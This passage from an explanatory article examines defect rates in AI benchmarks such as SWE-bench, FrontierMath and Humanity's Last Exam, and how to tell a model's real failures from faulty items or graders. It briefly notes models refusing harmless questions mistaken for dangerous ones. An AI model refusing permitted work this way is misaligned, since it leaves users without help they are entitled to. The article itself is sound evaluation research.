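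The estimated defect rate depends heavily on how many annotators must approve a question. All three annotators approved 84 of the questions, and two of the three approved another 10. If one objection had been enough to fail a question, the estimated rate would have been 16% instead of 6%.

Yao and colleagues note that they did not audit the rejected candidates, so their results do not measure how many sound questions the filters rejected. If the filters had rejected 500 candidates, the audit of accepted questions could have produced the same 94% whether 50 or 400 of those candidates were sound. To measure false rejections, a team also has to review a random sample of the rejected candidates, as the RARE team did.

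The 6% defect rate also applies to the questions as they were before the team removed the ones that failed the audit. After the removal, the benchmark still contained about 330 questions that the annotators had not checked. If 6% of those are defective, about 20 unusable questions remain.

### SWE-bench Verified

Re-audits can check how well the first reviewers did. SWE-bench is a coding benchmark built from problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests check that the rest of the code still works. The others check that the problem is solved, and they come from the code change that originally solved it, so their writers did not design them to assess other people's solutions.

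OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually strict audit of SWE-bench. The company recruited 93 software developers, who had to pass a test based on 50 tasks its own engineers had labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated the severity of two faults from 0 to 3: whether the description left out necessary information, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. The team removed a task if any developer rated either fault 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

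This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the roughly 540 left, the team kept as many as possible that were estimated to take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed too many tasks, but considered this worthwhile for greater confidence in those that remained.

An outside estimate in June 2025 was also reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At the same rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Allowing for faults in tasks that only one or two systems had solved, they put the overall share of invalid tasks between 5% and 10%.

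OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a higher rate. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because selecting tasks that a model fails raises the share of defective ones. The 82 defective tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers' verdicts are right, that is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably rarer among those 362, since o3 passed them consistently, but some of their tests could still accept incomplete solutions.

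Brand and Denain judged 35% of the tasks they checked to be invalid, a lower figure than OpenAI's, even though they were deliberately strict to estimate an upper bound. Selection probably doesn't explain the difference. They also looked at tasks that models failed, and their screen kept fewer tasks than OpenAI's, so it should have concentrated the defects at least as much. OpenAI's larger team probably noticed more faults or applied a different standard.

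The faults fall into two main groups. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the solution that the description did not mention. In one task, the model must fix a program that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams include declared types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a model can write a correct fix under another name and still fail.

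In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for things the task did not ask for. One such task comes from a code change that solved three problems in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, a missing root of an equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had assorted faults.

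A strict audit can leave this many defects if the original material is bad enough. Suppose 580 of the roughly 1,160 tasks that the first audit removed were defective. If at least 16% of the 540 remaining tasks were defective too, the reviewers missed at least 86. They would have caught up to 87% of the defects and still produced a benchmark with a defect rate of 16%.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it published these findings, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews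 identified 249 as broken.

The two results amount to 27% and 34% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's estimate is about 30%. Among the flagged tasks, the rates are 70% and 87%. Neither route covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so comparing the two can't show how many defects the filter missed. If 5% of those tasks are broken, the benchmark has about 22 more defective tasks. If reviewers checked a random sample of 60 of them and found no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate among the passed tasks would be about 5%.

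Models can pass broken tasks. The highest score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that top score fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agent route flagged as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers flagged.

An incomplete fix can pass some broken tasks because their tests check too little of what the task asks for. This was the engineers' most common label on each of about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 that the engineers considered broken mainly for other reasons. It may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly or remembered the original solution. Subtracting the broken tasks from the total therefore doesn't give a reliable ceiling on scores.

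### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Many take specialists hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and the team then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that about 1 in 20 problems had errors that needed correcting.

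Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answers or the marking program. At the time of that paper, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a slightly higher rate than the original estimate, 10%, to be cautious.

In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, it released a new version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

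| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 5% figure came from a random subsample and the 42% figure is a share of the whole benchmark, so the rise doesn't come from either team picking out problems that models failed. A small sample could explain part of it. For instance, two errors in 40 problems would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, but not with 42%. Epoch had also added problems since the first estimate, and the later figure may include less serious errors.

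The second reviewers probably missed many faults as well. If the true rate was 42% all along and the definition of an error had not changed, they caught only about one fault in eight. This is plausible for problems that can take days to solve, because a reviewer with less time may follow the author's solution without noticing a mistake.

The low estimate affected what Epoch concluded about AI. In October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and Epoch expected repeated attempts to raise this to no more than 70%, leaving at least 30% unsolved. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. With errors in 43% of the problems, defects could have accounted for the entire 30%.

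Errors in problems also lowered individual models' scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes faults in two problems, discovered while Epoch was evaluating models. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, which would add about 4 percentage points to its score on the 48-problem set. GPT-5 Pro should have received credit for one.

Before the June correction, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September. That is 40 of the 41 private problems. The model later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

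The rise from 38% to 97.6% reflects both better models and a better test. If all 19 faults in the original Tier 4 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 62%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and its reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Both rules made it more likely that incorrect answer keys would remain in the benchmark.

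In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, re-checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of experts and concluded that published research directly contradicted the keyed answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the keyed answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of it and predict that it is a solid, and published lists of the noble gases found on Earth do not include it.

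FutureHouse chose its questions by subject and format, so the 29% should not be applied to the whole exam. The HLE-Verified team later reviewed all 2,500 questions. After FutureHouse's audit, the exam's builders ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting a question as doubtful if even one expert disagreed raised this to 25%. The rule for combining verdicts changed the result by 7 points, about twice FutureHouse's margin of error, which covers only sampling uncertainty.

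### What a later solution adds

A defect estimate can fall without further human review, because a model may later solve items that nobody had solved before. If a model independently reaches the answer in the answer key, the key is probably right. Agreement among models on a different answer can be evidence of a wrong key, as in Yue and Vance's study of MMLU.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often models match the key on defective items. If a share $\rho$ of items is defective, and a model matches the key on a share $a$ of the sound items and a share $b$ of the defective ones, the chance that an item is defective after a match is

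$$\frac{\rho b}{\rho b + (1-\rho)a}$$

With $\rho = 16\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $b = 5\%$, a match reduces the chance of a defect from 16% to about 1%.

Memorization can make $b$ much larger. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed 38% of the faulty tasks. With $b = 38\%$, a match reduces the chance of a defect only to about 7%.

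In one of the 31 tasks, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this setting may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. It had evidently learned about the setting from the project's later history, so its success is no evidence that the description is complete.

Teams can test whether models have memorized benchmark tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change. A model that can do this may pass a faulty task without working out the solution.

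Even if a model isn't recalling the solution from memory, a pass on a coding task is limited evidence that the tests are fair. The model might happen to name its function `get_annotation` and pass the narrow test described earlier, while other correct fixes would fail. If the tests check too little, an incomplete fix may also pass.

A match is more informative for FrontierMath, whose answers are usually large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model is very unlikely to guess. OpenAI's models might still have memorized some answers, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. The results don't suggest that access helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6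 Astra missed only one problem in the revised tier, so it solved nearly all the held-back problems that remained.

These matches are strong evidence that the revised answers are right. However, Epoch used AI in the review that led to the corrections, and if any of the new answers came from a model, a later model could match them by making the same mistake.

A match also doesn't show that a problem measures what its writer intended. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The solution supports the answer key but is weaker evidence that the model could have done that work itself.

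## When a wrong answer shows a limit of the model

Even a perfect item audit would not make every wrong mark evidence of a model limit. A model can lose a mark for any of seven reasons:

- Residual defect: the item is faulty and the reviewers missed the fault.
- Grader: it marks a right response wrong.
- Prompt or tools: the instructions mislead the model, or a tool that it needs doesn't work.
- Token limit: the model runs out of space before it finishes. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.)
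- Refusal: the model declines to answer, for example because it takes a harmless question for a dangerous one.
- Chance: models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and this run happened to go wrong.
- Model limit: the model lacks the ability or the reliability that the task requires.

Reviewing benchmark questions addresses only the defects that remain in them. A model can also answer a sound question wrongly by chance. If this happens often, the model is unreliable, which is itself a limit, but one unlucky run doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

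### The same audit for a weak and a strong model

Defects account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose an audit leaves 20 defective questions in a benchmark of 1,000, and two models each fail 70% of those 20. One model fails 40% of the sound questions and the other fails 3%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 980 sound items | 392 | 29 |
| Failures on the 20 defective items | 14 | 14 |
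| Share of failures that fall on defective items | 3% | 32% |

The same audit therefore supports blaming the weaker model for a failure, but not the stronger one.

To bring the share of the stronger model's failures caused by defects down to 3%, the team would have to reduce the number of defects from 20 to one or two. A random sample could hardly confirm such a low rate, because that would take about 2,000 clean reviews and the benchmark has only 1,000 items. A defect rate of 2% may also be optimistic. At 16%, the minimum that OpenAI's re-audit implies for SWE-bench Verified, defects would account for about a quarter of the weaker model's failures and 82% of the stronger model's.

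Results from *Knowledge After Collapse*, the study of how models respond to false corrections, fit this pattern. Six larger models answered both wordings of a question correctly 54.4% of the time if the question had passed the human audit and 33.2% if it had failed, which is the 21-point gap mentioned earlier. For eight small models, the figures were 10.5% and 4.2%.

If the questions that failed the audit had been as easy as the others, the small models would have had about 2.5% fewer failures and the larger models about 12.5% fewer. Defects seem to explain a larger share of the more capable models' failures, though most failures in both groups have some other cause. These estimates are rough because the questions that failed the audit may have been harder for other reasons, and the two groups of models answered partly different questions.

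The audit mattered much less for the behaviour the study was designed to measure. Once a model had answered both wordings correctly, its chance of later accepting a false correction differed by only 2 to 3 points between questions that passed the audit and those that failed it, which is within the margin of error.

### Real failures among the label errors

When leading models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often assume that the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption on 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave 3,662 questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed 662 badly written questions, which left 3,000.

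On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and answer keys explained more than half of the models' failures. But real failures remained, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got every question right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

On questions about which of two events came second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. A pattern like this is stronger evidence of a model limit than a single failure, because many separately checked questions are unlikely to all have a fault that favours the same wrong answer.

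The cleaning method misses defective questions on which every model matches the key, but those don't add to the models' failures.

The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested date from January 2025, and newer ones do much better on simple questions. The team behind SimpleBench, a benchmark of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to report that nine people averaged 83.7%, beating every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. By November 2026 the team had crossed out that claim. Leading models still fail some simple questions, but these are harder to find, and the models often get the same question right on another try.

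### When the grader is wrong

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its grader, Omni-Judge, is a language model trained to compare a response with the answer key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited both the problems and the grader in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 of them. The team set aside 247 problems that a model can't solve from the text alone or that a grader can't mark against a short answer, such as requests for a proof. Five models then attempted the other 4,181, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini marked the responses.

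The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8%. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faulty items, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the answer and the key were the same fraction, but only one was in simplest form. In a harder case, the key was the sum of the smaller of $n+1-i$ and $2i-1$ for every $i$ from 1 to $n$, and GPT-5 answered $n(n+1)/3$, rounded up. Both give 10 when $n$ is 5, but showing that they are always equal requires a proof.

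The 96.4% covers only the answers on which the graders disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same with either grader, so each grader must have accepted about the same number of answers that the other rejected. For Gemini 3 Pro, the differences did not cancel out. On the hardest quarter of the problems, it scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, and switching to GPT-5 mini moved it into first place.

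Grader errors, like item defects, account for a larger share of a strong model's wrong marks. If the grader in the earlier example also rejected 1% of right answers, that would add about 6 wrong marks to the weaker model's 406 and about 10 to the stronger model's 43. Only a little over half of the stronger model's wrong marks would then be for wrong answers to sound items.

Checking the grader also exposed defects that the item audit had missed. Of the 100 disagreements, 14 involved a faulty item, of which 11 had a wrong or incomplete key and 3 had an ill-posed problem. The audit had covered the problem statements but not the keys. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers $m$ and $n$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since $9 \cdot 2 - 1 = 17$ divides $9^2 + 2^2 = 85$.

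A model can even be marked wrong for correctly reporting a defect in a question. In the original contests, 61 of the problems came with an image. When GPT-5 received only the text, it replied to 28 of them that it didn't have enough information, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

Simpler graders make mistakes too. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, a strict grading program expected a short answer, such as a name. Three of one model's eight failures in a follow-up test were full sentences that contained the right answer.

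### Prompts, settings and refusals

A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on questions with a false assumption. A classic question of this kind is how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah's ark). The model answered 18% correctly. When the researchers added an instruction to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, it answered 54% correctly. With ten or more worked examples, it answered more than 64% correctly.

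A wrong answer can also depend on the settings of the run. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, a small Llama model answered 7 of 46 questions correctly in the original run and 16 of 46 when the researchers repeated the test under corrected conditions. In the corrected run, they sent each of 276 requests three times, and the three outputs were always identical. Repeating a request under the same settings can therefore make a failure look fixed even if a different setup would change the answer.

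The same study shows why it helps to count refusals separately. After models had accepted a false correction, the researchers asked the original question again. Of 126 responses, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 declined to answer or hedged, and 2 gave some other answer. If the benchmark records only right and wrong, it scores the 36 refusals and hedges the same as the 20 repeated false answers, although a model that declines to answer has not endorsed anything false.

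### The river-crossing dispute

A dispute in 2025 shows how easily researchers can blame a model for failing an impossible task. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles became complex enough. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat had three seats regardless of the number of pairs. The models failed every version with more than five pairs, but those versions can't be solved with a three-seat boat.

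Those versions have no solution. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that in the older puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, where the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries, six or more of each can't all get across using a three-seat boat. Any valid plan for the actors and agents would also satisfy the missionaries' looser rule, so the actors and agents can't cross either.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the apparent failures on the design of the experiment. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They still defended their conclusion, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

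Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. A boat that is only just big enough leaves very few valid sequences of moves, while adding pairs doesn't necessarily make the puzzle harder.

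The failures with six or more pairs were therefore due to defective items. The failures with three pairs are much more likely to be the models' own. The three-pair puzzle is solvable, Gemini had little trouble with small versions like it, and its 11-move solution is too short for a token limit to matter. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) avoids the original mistake by working out which versions are solvable and including a four-seat boat for larger groups.

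A token limit was a more plausible explanation for failures on another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. The *Comment* quotes a model's answer that stopped partway, with a note that this was to keep it short.

To test this explanation, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still struggled from about eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. But a model can understand the puzzle and still fail it. If it gets 99.5% of its moves right and one mistake ruins the attempt, it will complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks only 28% of the time.

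### Right once, but not every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of unreliability with 544 simple prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants. On the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total.

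The top five of the 18 models got 96–98% of prompts right on a single try and solved every family in at least one of four tries. But when every try had to succeed, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. These failures mostly show unreliability, since the models could do the tasks but did not do them every time.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of answers right and passed 92.4% of families. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, it would have passed only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of them. Its errors must therefore cluster in certain families. Rerunning the questions may quickly expose a weakness in those families but reveal none in the others.

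Defective items could also cause clusters of errors. The team kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and selecting for failure raises the share of defective items. But at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, so few of the seeds can have a wrong answer key.

The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' scores. A model's failure on an easy prompt therefore doesn't show that it is worse than people at that kind of task.

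Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A failure that persists when a model has more time to reason is more likely to show a limit of the model, but if the failure disappears, the reasoning setting was at least part of the cause.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction for language in the 1960s. Speakers who know the grammar still make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. By the same reasoning, a model that solves a problem on three tries out of four has the competence to solve it, and the wrong answer is a failure of performance.

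The usual reply is that users care about performance. A shop that uses a model to count stock gains nothing from knowing that the model could have counted correctly. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model that is right 96–98% of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks. At 97% per step, it has less than a 50% chance of completing 23 steps without an error.

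Whether competence or performance matters depends on the claim. Repeated success under fair conditions refutes the claim that a model can't count objects. But occasional failures support the claim that it shouldn't count stock unsupervised, however often it succeeds. Inability and unreliability are both limits of the model, but benchmark builders should say which one they mean.

People can appeal to competence to excuse any failure by blaming the conditions. To make the argument testable, they should name a change in conditions that leads to success without doing part of the task for the model. The GPT-3 experiment is a borderline case. The model could often find a false assumption when told to look for one, but the original questions tested whether it would notice the assumption unprompted, and the added instruction removed that part of the test.

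A single correct answer doesn't prove competence either. One Omni-MATH problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem statement from a 2023 contest. Nobody could work this out without seeing the other problems, yet GPT-5's answer matched the answer key, possibly because it had memorized the answer.

### What a sound item measures

A model can consistently fail a sound item and still have the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended ability. The neon-sign prompt is categorised as colour identification, but a model also has to read the words, find the third letter of each and keep the colours in order. If it miscounts the letters, it fails even if it has no trouble with colours. Asking for the colour of a single letter would help to find the cause.

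Kelly and colleagues knew about this problem. In a pilot with 500 prompts, they found that broad categories often mixed several skills, so they defined narrower ones and required each seed prompt to target just one. Isolating one skill is difficult even for very simple tasks, as the neon sign example shows.

The problem is worse when a test was designed for people. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which people need understanding to pass. That understanding is also useful in legal practice, but a model's high score shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. Failures can mislead in the same way. If a person can't count the mugs in a picture, we would expect them to struggle with harder tasks too, but a model that miscounts them may still be excellent at mathematics.

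The wording of a question can also affect what it measures. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions reduced the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Some of the original correct answers therefore probably came from familiarity with the text of the questions. But rewording can introduce defects, so reviewers should check the new versions before attributing the drop to the models.

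*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of how researchers apply psychological testing methods to language models, reports that small changes to a prompt's form, syntax or order of options can systematically change the output. These changes should make no difference, so a failure on one version of a question is weak evidence about a broad ability such as legal reasoning.

### Attributing a single failure

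To find out why a model failed a particular item, a reviewer can work through six steps:

1. Have someone recheck the item without seeing the key or the model's response. If their answer differs from the key, the item may be defective.
2. Regrade the response. A person looks for an equivalent answer, a right answer in an unexpected format, or a justified reply that information is missing.
3. Rerun the item several times with different random seeds. Mixed results suggest unreliability, though an ambiguous question can also produce them. Repeated failure suggests either an inability or a defect that the first step missed.
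4. Vary the wording without changing the answer. If the model succeeds on most versions, the failure depends on how the question was put.
5. Read the transcript. It may contain a refusal, a tool error or an unfinished answer, or show where the reasoning went wrong.
6. See whether a person or another system succeeds under the same conditions. If one does, the task is possible in that set-up, and a model limit becomes more likely.

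The conditions in the last step need to be the same for the human and the model. Most of the models in *Knowledge After Collapse* could write no more than 160 tokens and had little or no room to reason first, so a fair human comparison would be someone answering quickly from memory, not someone with a search engine and half an hour.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains a failure that is fairly easy to attribute to the model. Four people and their supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg, and the model has to work out how many crossings they need. The total weight is 290 kg, so the answer is one. The question is sound, and no grader could reasonably accept Claude 3.5's answer of five.

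In the transcript, the model correctly added up the weights and noted that 290 kg was within the limit, then said they couldn't all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg. It had all the information it needed but contradicted itself. The question is a simplified version of a puzzle with a 100 kg boat, so the model may have been following the solution to the harder puzzle. This was a real failure by the model, but a single response can't show whether it would make the same mistake every time. Testing that would require rerunning the question and trying versions of the question with different weights.

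Working through all six steps for every failure is practical only if there are few failures. The stronger model in the earlier example has 43, which would take about 14 hours at 20 minutes each. For the weaker model, which has 406, a team could check a random sample and use it to estimate how many failures are the model's own.

If the team corrects an answer key or a grading rule, it should rescore every model, as van Noord and Voors did with their word puzzles.
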